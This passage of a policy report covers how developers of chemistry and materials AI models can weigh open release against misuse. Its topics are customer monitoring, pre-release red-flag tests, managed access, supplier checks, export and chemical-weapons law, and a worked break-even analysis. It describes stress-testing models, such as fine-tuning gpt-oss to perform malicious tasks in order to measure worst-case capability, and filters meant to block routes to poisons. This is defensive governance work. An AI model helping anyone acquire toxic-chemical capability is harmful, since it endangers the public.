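- hidden identities or locations behind sensitive work
- rapid work on new ingredients or intermediates without a clear commercial or research reason

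They want the OPCW to develop such a list with experts from member countries and keep it up to date. Some of the people identified this way may mean no harm, because misuse can also come from mistakes, ignorance or lack of skill. A provider that sees a student planning an unexpectedly dangerous reaction could warn the student instead of closing the account.

Most of these signs also fit honest work. A drug company may try dozens of new intermediates in a week, and hide its location because it fears industrial espionage. The provider can judge whether a customer has a good reason only if it knows who the customer is and what they do. Logs are therefore much more useful alongside identity checks than alone.

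Honest users lose some secrecy, as they do with any hosted service. The provider can reduce this problem by screening requests automatically inside the customer's private instance, so that its staff see only flagged requests, and by deleting ordinary records after a set time. It should also decide in advance who will read the alerts, how quickly, and when to contact the authorities. It can test the system by having a staff member make a series of harmless requests that should trigger an alert, without telling the reviewers.

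### Tests before release

A red-flag test checks whether a model has a particular dangerous ability. The OPCW's experts cite a 2025 proposal by Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues, *Dual-Use Capabilities of Concern of Biological AI Models*. The proposal identifies abilities that could contribute to serious harm and recommends testing biological models for them and adding technical safeguards where necessary. Testing this way takes less effort than restricting every model, because models that pass need no further controls.

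If a model's weights will be public, the test should cover what the model could do after others modify it. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way before releasing it, according to Özcan and colleagues. It delayed the release, trained the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, and published the weights after concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available.

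Özcan and colleagues call this approach sensible but object that OpenAI judged itself by its own changing standards, with no outside oversight. Within weeks, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's test was still useful because it could have led the company to withhold its model, but one company can't prevent an ability from becoming available if its competitors release similar models without testing for it.

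A chemistry developer can copy the method on a smaller scale. For a synthesis planner, it could run the harmless-target comparison described earlier, then repeat it after retraining the planner on extra reactions. For a generative model, it could measure how well the model meets a harmless request that is about as difficult as the dangerous one. Before the test, the developer should write down which result would stop the release, because after months of work it will be tempted to explain away a bad result. It should also publish the method and the general conclusion, but not details that would help someone misuse the model.

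### Vetting partners

A developer can examine a few partners far more closely than thousands of downloaders. It can find out who owns the company, who will use the model, what they plan to make and who will receive the results. If each check takes a day, one person could check 20 partners in a month but would need about 90 years to check 20,000 downloaders.

Vetting works well for organisations with a record that outsiders can examine, but badly for start-ups and for universities in countries the developer knows little about. It can also miss a change of plan. A partner that begins with aircraft coatings may later ask for help with a weapon, so the agreement should require approval for each new purpose and end if the partner's owner changes.

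A partner that receives the weights also has to protect them from theft. The developer can avoid this risk by keeping the model on its own servers, or reduce it by sending only results. If the partner needs its own copy, the developer should ask how the partner stores it, which employees can access it and how quickly the partner would report a theft.

### Managed access

Managed access falls between publishing a model and sharing it only with partners. Everyone can use a restricted version, and people with a good reason can apply for more. DeepMind came close to this with AlphaFold 3 in 2024, when it offered a limited website for non-commercial work and let academics apply for the weights.

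The developer of a synthesis planner could do something similar. A public version would plan routes to ordinary molecules and refuse anything close to a known poison. Pesticide companies, antidote researchers and laboratories that analyse samples for the OPCW could apply for a version with fewer limits. The developer would run both versions on its own servers and keep logs of both, because an employee of an approved organisation could still misuse the model.

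This arrangement would greatly reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 false alarms in the earlier example came from 40 specialist organisations. Approving those 40 would remove 70% of the false alarms and let the developer review the rest more carefully. The developer could also make the public filter stricter without stopping the specialists' work.

Developers could draw on proposals for biology to decide which models need this treatment. They could use red-flag tests like those Pannu and colleagues propose, publish the models that pass and put the others behind managed access. A chemistry journal could ask the developers of a powerful planner for their test results, and accept managed access in place of public weights if reviewers can use the model. That would avoid a repeat of the dispute over AlphaFold 3's missing code. According to the OPCW's experts, journal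 editors and scientific societies discussed safeguards for publishing AI work on biological systems at a US National Academies workshop in 2025.

Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might one day give the weights of some advanced models only to verified users for approved purposes, much as some medical databases restrict access. This would let scientists retrain a model and keep their structures private. But every extra copy increases the chance of a leak:

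Chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − chance per holder)^(number of holders)

If each of 50 holders has a 1% chance of losing its copy in a given year, the chance that at least one loses its copy that year is about 39%. For the riskiest models, hosted access is therefore safer than sending weights to many verified users.

Managed access also gives the developer power over its users. A company that sells both a planner and its own chemicals might deny a rival access and call the refusal a safety decision. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and an appeal to someone outside the company would make such refusals harder. Small laboratories would also need a simple way to apply, perhaps through a university or scientific society that can vouch for them.

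### Checks by suppliers and remote laboratories

Someone who has a dangerous design still needs ingredients, equipment and a place to work. Checks on getting these apply no matter which model the person used, including models that are already public. A chemical supplier can ask who is buying and why, refuse a suspicious order and report it. This adds some paperwork for honest buyers, but suppliers can reduce it by checking regular customers once and concentrating on unusual orders.

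Özcan and colleagues want companies that make DNA to order to screen requests more strictly as AI spreads expert knowledge. Chemistry has no equally convenient place to screen orders, because thousands of companies sell chemicals and many ingredients have ordinary uses. Suppliers therefore have to consider combinations of purchases and who the customer is, but each may see only some of what a customer buys.

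Remote laboratories can see more, since their customers send complete instructions. The OPCW's experts point to controls in the laboratory's systems, including limits on who can log in, what the system records and which jobs it accepts. The laboratory can also investigate new customers, set up a process for handling suspicious requests and train staff to recognise controlled chemicals. A qualified person should approve any experiment that the software can't classify, and the laboratory needs good computer security so that nobody can alter an approved job.

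These checks can fail like any others, so authorities could test them with supervised trial orders. They are also the only protection left from a combined system once the weights are public. Suppose that a gate turns away half of the people who intend harm, a filter stops 80% of the rest, and suppliers stop half of those who remain:

Share who get past all three = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5%

If the developer publishes the weights, the gate and the filter no longer apply, and 50% get past the suppliers. The calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. But someone skilled enough to defeat one may be better than average at defeating the others, so the true figure for the combined system would probably be higher than 5%.

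A developer can help strengthen these outside checks by giving the OPCW private access to a new planner before publishing anything. OPCW experts could then look for dangerous routes that start from uncontrolled chemicals, and the authorities could warn suppliers and remote laboratories in confidence before anyone can download the planner.

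## Checking the law before releasing or sharing a model

Export law is the first thing to check, because it can restrict private sharing more than publication. An American developer that sends an unpublished synthesis planner to the OPCW in The Hague is exporting it, and may need a government licence. The same developer could usually post the planner on a public website without one. The chemical weapons treaty, AI law, and the conditions set by funders, journals and data owners come next.

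### Publishing under US export rules

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), administered by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, cover goods, software and technology with ordinary uses, including many that also have military uses. Under the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations apply to almost everything in the United States and to US-made items anywhere in the world. A model trained in California is still subject to them when a partner in Japan holds it, unless an exclusion applies.

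The most useful exclusion is for published work. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online copy of the rule, excludes unclassified software and technology from the EAR once they are available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting them on an open website is enough. The exclusion also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that a researcher sends to foreign co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers, provided the researcher intends to make it public if it is accepted for publication or presentation. Some encryption software and ready-to-run files for making guns remain controlled even when public, but this hardly affects chemistry.

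MatterGen and the recent Orb models pass this test easily. UMA is a harder case because Meta excludes some countries and requires anyone who redistributes the weights to keep its licence terms. The rule doesn't mention gated downloads. Whether a general interatomic potential passes probably matters little, since most items under the EAR don't need an export licence for most destinations. Items not on the Commerce Control List, the government's list of sensitive goods and technology, mainly need one for embargoed countries, blacklisted organisations and weapons-related uses.

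AI model weights briefly had their own entry on that list, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created in January 2025 for certain advanced closed models. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations and exempted open-weight models. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026 in the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the entry for weights is gone. A developer using an August copy of the regulations would still find a provision that refers to the entry.

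Unpublished results of fundamental research, meaning work that scientists ordinarily publish and share, are also outside the EAR as long as the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. A short delay to file patents, such as the 60 days in a typical partnership contract, doesn't change this, but a clause that lets the company forbid publication can bring the results under the EAR. The protection covers only what the research produces, so any controlled data a partner supplies for the project stays controlled.

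### One model by both routes

Suppose a start-up in Ohio builds a model that predicts the properties of the single-crystal nickel alloys in jet-engine blades. It also has the furnace test results behind the model and several casting recipes. A German maker of civil aircraft engines wants all three. One of the start-up's engineers is an Indian citizen on a work visa.

If the start-up posts everything on a public website under the MIT licence, all of it counts as published. The German company, the engineer and anyone else can download it.

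If the start-up sends the files to the German company in confidence, it is exporting them and has to classify each part. The control list includes technology for making some turbine blades from these alloys, so the recipes may well need a licence. It is less clear whether the predictor needs one, because estimating an alloy's strength is different from knowing how to cast a blade. The start-up can ask the Bureau to rule on the classification.

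Giving the engineer access raises a separate problem, because showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This is called a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to US permanent residents. It also leaves out object code, the compiled form of a program, so the engineer could run a compiled version of the predictor but might need a licence to read its source code or the recipes. Weights are probably controlled in the same way as source code, because Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats access to them as a likely release of technology.

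Storing encrypted files on a foreign cloud server is not an export if the encryption meets set standards, nobody else holds the key, and the server isn't in a country under a US arms embargo. Giving someone a password that opens controlled files requires the same permission as sending them the files.

The German company may later build its own version. Foreign technology usually falls outside the EAR if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for a few destinations such as Iran, and the company files a one-time report. Some turbine technology has no such allowance. If the recipes fall into that group, US rules still apply to the German version, however small the American share.

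The start-up may thus be free to publish the recipes to the whole world, including foreign air forces, even though it can't send them to one company in an allied country. The lack of a licence requirement is therefore not evidence that publishing them is safe.

Before sharing anything privately, the start-up should also check its partner against the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that need special permission. A rule from 2025 would extend the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends that rule until 10 January 2027. Anyone signing a long agreement in December should find out now who owns the partner.

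### Where publication doesn't help

Military technology comes under separate rules, the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which define public information more narrowly. Posting something online isn't one of the listed ways to make it public, and the protection for fundamental research covers only accredited American universities. If the Ohio start-up's alloy were designed for a fighter engine, the company should ask the State Department which rules apply before publishing anything.

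The Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission control some nuclear technology. A laboratory planning an American counterpart to MACE-Osaka26, the interatomic potential for nuclear materials, should check with the Energy Department first, particularly if it adds measurements or process data. The EAR separately restrict the help that Americans, wherever they are, can give to foreign chemical or nuclear weapons programmes, even if the model involved has been published.

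### Hosted models

The law on hosted access is unsettled. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two language models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government agreed to lift the controls less than three weeks later (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

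The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that using a hosted model is an export, because the user gets answers but never sees the weights or the code. In 2016 the Bureau explained that potential access to technology does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. The government could reply that people can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers (distillation). But people can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, and the deemed-export rule still excludes object code.

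Another theory in the essay may matter more for chemistry. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers could be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item. On that view, a company that hosts a synthesis planner might not need a licence to give a foreign customer an account, but might need one to give that customer a particular route to a controlled chemical. An output filter that checks requests against the control list would help with licensing as well as misuse.

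The Commerce Department can impose such a requirement on one company by letter, without warning. A hosted service that knows its customers' locations and citizenship could keep serving some of them after receiving such a letter.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation and the British rules also exclude technology in the public domain, in nearly the same words as the American rule. Under both, copyright conditions do not disqualify technology from this exclusion, so licences such as MIT and the GPL are safe on this point.

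The exclusion for research is narrower. It covers basic scientific research, meaning work done mainly to discover fundamental principles rather than to reach a practical goal such as a better battery electrolyte. A European laboratory that shares an unpublished model with an American partner may therefore be unable to rely on the exclusion, even though the results would count as fundamental research in the United States.

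Neither system has a general equivalent of the deemed export. A foreign chemist working in Munich can usually see controlled technology, but emailing it to the same chemist in Toronto is an export. Both systems also require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows it is meant for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose, so the same substance can be legal for one use and illegal for another. Any toxic chemical, and any ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons.

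The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may check. Schedule 1 contains past weapons and similar chemicals with little or no other use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities. OPCW's expert group notes that future threats may not appear on the schedules. The ban would still cover them, because it depends on a chemical's intended purpose. A planner that blocks only scheduled chemicals therefore blocks less than the treaty prohibits.

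The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention list chemicals, so a model can't be on them. The treaty also counts munitions and devices specially designed for use with them as chemical weapons, but a model is neither. Publishing a planner or a toxicity predictor needs no permission under the Convention.

The treaty also forbids governments to help anyone carry out banned activities, and requires them to make the same acts crimes for people on their territory and for their own citizens abroad. In the United States, it is a crime to knowingly help someone make a chemical weapon. Publishing a general planner for drug chemists is very unlikely to count as this crime, but helping a customer after learning that they want to poison people could well count, even if the developer only adjusts a model.

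The schedules matter more directly when a developer tests predictions in a laboratory. Governments may allow work with Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in strictly limited quantities. A company that wants to check its toxicity predictor against a nerve agent should preferably use published measurements, or else ask its national authority before testing.

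### Whether AI law reaches a model of atoms

The EU AI Act places most of its duties for model developers on makers of general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the rough test in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. An interatomic potential produces energies and forces, so it doesn't meet the second condition, however large it is.

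UMA also falls below the threshold for training compute. Wood and colleagues estimated their training budget at on the order of 10²² operations, so the comparison below is rough.

| Legal threshold | Operations | UMA's training as a share |
|---|---|---|
| EU guideline for a general-purpose model | 10²³ | About a tenth |
| EU presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | 10²⁵ | About a thousandth |
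| California and New York laws on frontier models | 10²⁶ | About a ten-thousandth |

The state laws, both signed in 2025, are written for the largest general-purpose models. UMA would need roughly 10,000 times as much training compute to reach their threshold, and it would still not be general-purpose. Computing thresholds are a poor guide to chemical risk, because none of these laws would have applied to the software in the 2022 toxicity experiment, which ran on an ordinary computer.

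The AI Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This probably covers a potential that chemists, including those at a company, use to look for catalysts. It would not cover a predictor that controls a reactor in a working factory, and if a failure there could injure people, the Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems might apply.

Chemistry language models need a more careful legal check. A laboratory that connects someone else's language model to its own planner is usually not the language model's provider. If the laboratory retrains the model, the Commission's guidelines treat it as a new provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴, about 100 times UMA's whole computing budget, so few chemistry groups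 will get near it.

Those that do can use a partial exemption for open-source releases. It removes some duties to supply technical documents, but the developer still has to respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, or to licences that forbid commercial use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users.

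### Funders, journals and data owners

A developer who complies with every law above can still break a funding contract. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, requires the projects it funds to publish their papers with free access. It also requires their data to be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", which allows exceptions for commercial and security reasons. In the United States, a 2022 White House memo told agencies to ensure, by the end of 2025, that the papers they fund and the data behind them are free to access on publication. These rules cover papers and data, and it is unclear whether a model's weights count as either. The developer should get the funder's answer in writing before promising a partner exclusive use.

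*Nature* and its sister journals expect authors to share data and code, and to disclose any restrictions when they submit a paper. The editors can make exceptions, as they did for AlphaFold 3, but if they refuse, a developer who has already signed a secrecy agreement may have nothing it is allowed to share.

Data licences can stop a release late in a project, as with the CCDC's ban on training with its crystal structures or datasets with non-commercial terms. European universities may have more freedom than these licences allow. EU copyright law lets research organisations copy databases they can lawfully use to analyse them by computer for scientific research, and a contract can't remove that right. But the 2019 directive that created the right doesn't specify whether a university may then publish weights trained on the data. A university that wants to publish them needs either the data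 owner's consent or a lawyer willing to defend publishing without it.

The presidential order that created the Genesis Mission calls for standard agreements on sharing data and models, and for clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercial use. It also requires the Energy Department to vet outside users and make them follow export controls. The order itself doesn't divide the rights to a model that a company brings into the programme, so the company's agreement should state what it brought, who owns any version trained on government data, and whether the company may publish that version.

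### What no law settles

None of these laws requires the developer of an ordinary materials model to assess whether the model could help someone do harm. A developer who meets every legal requirement therefore still needs the tests and safeguards in the previous two sections.

It is also unclear who is liable if someone downloads a model and uses it to hurt another person. For products sold after 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules treat software as a product and make its maker liable for injuries caused by defects. The rules exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A toxicity predictor might be defective if it wrongly rates a poison as safe, but it is working as designed if it correctly identifies a poison for a murderer.

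American courts haven't decided whether model weights count as speech, which the Constitution protects from many government restrictions. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) calls the question unclear but argues that any system for licensing weights should still include protections for speech.

The exclusion for published models may not last in its present form. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), the American and Chinese governments have both signalled that they plan to rein in open-weight models, and China was considering export restrictions on Chinese ones. A laboratory that relies on a Chinese potential such as DPA4 should keep a copy of the version it uses. A developer planning a release should check the export rules again in the week it publishes.

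## A worked decision for three models

A developer who has met every legal requirement still has to decide whether to publish. This section follows an invented laboratory that has built three models: a general interatomic potential, a generative model that proposes porous crystals for carbon capture, and a molecule generator that scores its molecules for toxicity and passes them to a synthesis planner. For each model, the laboratory can publish the weights or use the model only with chosen partners. All figures for this laboratory, including those in the tables, are illustrative.

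### The rule and its break-even point

Open release is better than the partner route if:

Extra benefit of open release > added probability of serious harm × size of that harm

The extra benefit is what people gain from open release beyond what they would gain through partnerships. Suppose 400 outside groups would each save $60,000 by using a model, and the laboratory would lose $4 million because its lead over rivals would end sooner. The extra benefit is then $24 million − $4 million = $20 million.

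The added probability is the chance, over five years, of a serious harm that would not have happened under the partner route. Suppose the harm is a poisoning that kills 1,000 people. US agencies price deaths by what people pay to avoid small risks. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) gives the example of people who would pay $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, which works out to $9 million per life. A thousand deaths would then cost $9 billion, and medical treatment and cleanup might bring the total to $10 billion.

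Break-even added probability = $20 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.2%

Sunstein, who used to oversee the White House's review of US regulations, recommends break-even calculations when officials can't quantify something important. In 2014 the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new cars, although on most assumptions they would cost at least $200 million more than the benefits it could price. The department had to judge whether the other benefits, such as sparing parents from running over their own children, made up the difference. The laboratory likewise only has to judge whether the probability is above or below 0.2%.

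### Three estimates, each changed tenfold

The laboratory starts with 0.001% for the potential, which predicts nothing about toxicity. It chooses 0.01% for the crystal generator, in case someone finds an unforeseen harmful use. It chooses 1% for the third model because it helps users both choose a molecule and plan how to make it. The laboratory then repeats the calculation with each estimate ten times lower and ten times higher. The table shows the extra benefit minus the expected harm, so a positive figure favours open release.

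| Model | Estimate ÷ 10 | First estimate | Estimate × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interatomic potential | 0.0001%: +$19.99 million | 0.001%: +$19.9 million | 0.01%: +$19 million |
| Porous-crystal generator | 0.001%: +$19.9 million | 0.01%: +$19 million | 0.1%: +$10 million |
| Molecule generator with planner | 0.1%: +$10 million | 1%: −$80 million | 10%: −$980 million |

The laboratory should publish the first two models under any of these estimates, so it has little reason to pay for better estimates. The decision on the third model reverses if the estimate falls tenfold, so experts' time is worth far more on that model than on the other two.

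Suppose the laboratory arrived at the 1% by assuming that ten groups would try to poison people during the five years, and that the model would raise each group's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. If only one group would try, the added probability is 0.1% and the laboratory should publish. With two groups, it is 0.2%, which is the break-even point. Machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of how many such groups exist, so the laboratory should ask people who investigate them. Chemists can judge how much the model would help, using results from a planning test on harmless molecules.

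Suppose this advice costs $300,000, and there is a 30% chance that it lowers the estimate to 0.1%. Publishing would then be worth $10 million, so the advice is worth about $3 million on average. If the experts still disagree widely, the laboratory should keep the model private for now, because it can publish later but nobody can undo a release. Withholding a safe model would cost at most $20 million, far less than publishing a dangerous one could cost.

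Such estimates will always be rough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on unlikely disasters, points out that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from experts' judgement. They can't avoid this by doing nothing, because that is also a choice with consequences.

### When the reasoning is wrong

An estimate can be wrong by much more than a factor of ten if the argument behind it has a flaw. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for this:

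Probability of harm = (probability if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (probability if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the laboratory has overlooked something important about its potential, and that in this case the added probability is 1%, as high as for the planner. The corrected estimate is:

(0.001% × 0.99) + (1% × 0.01) ≈ 0.011%

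This is 11 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can be wrong without anyone retracting it.

The laboratory should still publish the potential, because 0.011% is well below 0.2%. The chance of a flaw would have to reach about 20% to change the answer. A second assessment would reduce that chance if it used a different argument rather than just checking the first.

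The estimated size of the harm can also be wrong. Someone who opposed every release could imagine a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, which would lower the break-even point to 0.0002% and block the release of even the interatomic potential. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers a similar objection by saying that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answer doesn't work for an interatomic potential, whose probability of causing a disaster is tiny. The laboratory can instead ask anyone who proposes a larger harm to describe the steps that lead to it, and then estimate the probability of that particular harm, which should be much lower for a $10 trillion catastrophe than for a $10 billion one.

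### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Research groups would get most of the $20 million, while the people who might be poisoned would probably never have heard of the model. The laboratory could allow for this by counting harm double, which would lower the break-even point to 0.1%. It would still publish the first two models, but even at the lowest estimate, the third would only break even.

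Some benefits can't sensibly be given a dollar value. Open weights let a student in a poor country do research that would otherwise need a rich university, and let critics check the laboratory's claims. Sunstein warns that what people would pay for something may not show how much it improves their lives, and gives the example of wheelchair users' access to public bathrooms. The laboratory can use the break-even method here too. Under the first estimate for the third model, the unpriced benefits would have to be worth more than $80 million to justify publishing it. For the first two models, they only add to an already good case for publishing.

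The rule also sets no limit on total risk. Suppose the laboratory publishes 20 models over several years, each with an extra benefit of $20 million and an added 0.1% chance of a mass poisoning. Each model passes, and so does the whole series, because the benefits total $400 million and the expected harm is about $200 million. But the chance of at least one mass poisoning is now about 2%, which many people would object to however much the research was worth.

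The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore recommends that companies or regulators decide how much risk they will tolerate before they compare small increases in risk. The laboratory could set a cap, such as 0.5% for all its releases over ten years. The first two models would use very little of that cap, while the third alone would exceed it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Other laboratories may have similar models and face the same decision. Suppose that ten laboratories each have a planner that is too dangerous to publish, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide separately:

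Chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem. It can arise even if everyone is acting for the common good, because the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many others could have done the same, but his rabbits were enough to start a plague that destroyed large areas of land.

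The 40% figure depends on the laboratories making independent mistakes. If all ten relied on the same test and the same reasoning, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would be 5%. For real laboratories the chance is somewhere in between, since they read the same papers but employ different people.

Laboratories can reduce the problem by sharing their evidence, voting, or following the decision of an institution they all accept. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different sources, until a conference at Asilomar the following February produced safety guidelines. Ten laboratories with similar planners could do something like this, but they would first have to find one another and then discuss their worries without publicising them.

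A laboratory that can't consult the others can raise its own standard for publishing. In Bostrom and colleagues' mathematical model, a person should require a larger apparent benefit before acting when more people could take the same step. The invented laboratory might publish only if its estimate were at most a tenth of the break-even level, or 0.02%. The potential passes easily, and so does the crystal generator unless the laboratory also allows for the chance that its reasoning is flawed. That raises the generator's estimate from 0.01% to 0.0199%, which only just passes.

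Deferring to others has drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues accept that much progress came from people who defied the majority, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress, and that people who want to stop something should point to a specific harm. This is a good reason to release the potential, since nobody in the laboratory can describe a likely harm from it, but it does not justify releasing the planner, because they can describe a likely harm from that.

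Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that later checks often catch one person's mistake. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because the drug would still face many safety tests. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, new technologies and areas with weak regulation. A crystal from the laboratory's generator would also have to pass many tests before a factory used it. Someone using the planner to make a poison would skip such tests, which leaves mainly the checks by chemical suppliers and remote laboratories.

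### If an equivalent model is already public

The strongest practical argument for publishing the third model would be that people can already download one like it. The AI company Thinking Machines used this argument in 2026 for its language model Inkling. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, it trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with dangerous tasks than existing open models. It didn't consider this enough, and also asked whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. Similarly, a planner could be no more accurate than existing ones but much easier for a beginner to run.

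An equivalent public model reduces the benefit of publishing as well as the risk. Suppose a rival publishes a planner about as good as the laboratory's. The added probability falls from 1% to 0.05%, but the extra benefit falls from $20 million to $4 million, because most users are happy with the rival's planner. The break-even point is now 0.04%, which is below the added probability, so the laboratory should still keep its planner private. If the benefit fell only to $6 million, the laboratory should publish.

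The argument is much weaker when the equivalent doesn't exist yet. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building a bomb and told colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed. A laboratory that expects a rival to publish soon could make the same mistake. If several laboratories reason this way, each may publish because it expects the others to.

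### Choices between open and closed

The laboratory can apply the rule to several forms of release for its third model, comparing each with the partner route.

| Form of release | Extra benefit | Added probability | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the data on ordinary reactions and keep the weights | $4 million | 0.01% | $1 million | +$3 million |
| Publish last year's planner without the molecule generator | $8 million | 0.04% | $4 million | +$4 million |
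| Hosted access with identity checks and a filter | $12 million | 0.05% | $5 million | +$7 million |
| Gated download | $16 million | 0.8% | $80 million | −$64 million |
| Open weights | $20 million | 1% | $100 million | −$80 million |

On these figures, hosted access is best. A gated download is nearly as risky as open weights, because any approved user could leak or share a copy. The laboratory would have missed hosted access if it had considered only open release and partnerships.

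Developers of materials models already use some of these mixed forms. Google DeepMind (2023) released the crystals GNoME predicted, and Berkeley Lab called the contribution the largest addition of stability data from any group to the Materials Project, a public database with more than 400,000 registered users. In October 2026, *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* used two of GNoME's public files and Materials Project records to compare which crystals two versions of DFT classify as stable.

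Microsoft did the reverse with its interatomic potential MatterSim, publishing weights but training the model on a closed dataset of 17 million structures, according to Matbench Discovery's *MatterSim v1 5M*. The software's page on PyPI, a public library of Python programs, offers two small models for download and directs users to a Microsoft cloud service for "more advanced" ones. Microsoft probably did this for commercial reasons, but a developer worried about misuse could split a release the same way.

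### Moving in stages

A laboratory can also start with partners and widen access as it learns more. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts general-purpose models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can publish green models, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should suspend the release of red ones. One of its examples is the Chinese language model GLM-5.3, which security partners tested first. Other users then got access through a hosted service, and the developer published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

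The invented laboratory could treat its third model as yellow:

| Stage | Who can use the model | Test before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | Three vetted companies, on the laboratory's servers | In the planning test on harmless molecules, the improvement stays below a limit set in advance |
| Gated access | Anyone who passes an identity check, still on the laboratory's servers | The filter blocks 300 test requests in a row, and a year of logs reveals no serious misuse |
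| Open access | Anyone who downloads the weights | No later stage |

Before moving to open access, the laboratory should also retrain the model to make it as dangerous as it safely can, then ask outside experts for a new estimate of the added probability. It would publish only if that estimate is 0.02% or lower. The second stage uses hosted access instead of a gated download so that the laboratory can still withdraw access.

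The model may never reach the last stage. Thinking Machines also says its stages needn't end with open weights, and admits it hasn't yet settled what evidence should justify each step. Staging also makes users wait while the tests run. For the potential, a year's delay would probably do more harm than the tests could prevent.

### Who should decide

The people who built a model should explain it to those who decide, but they shouldn't have the final say. They get most of the credit if the laboratory publishes, and they may know little about poisons or the people who use them. The director could decide on the advice of five reviewers, including a synthetic chemist, a specialist in chemical weapons and someone with no stake in the laboratory. The OPCW or a national AI safety institute may be able to suggest reviewers.

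The reviewers should vote, and none should have a veto. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also applies when any one person can block a good idea. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that they block the model is 41% if each has a veto, and 0.9% if blocking takes a majority.

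A full review of every model would waste the reviewers' time. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) recommends that regulators concentrate on a narrow class of advanced chemical models, such as those trained on sensitive data that few people can get. The laboratory could likewise ask one outside chemist to check a short assessment of the potential and the crystal generator, and send only the third model to all five reviewers.

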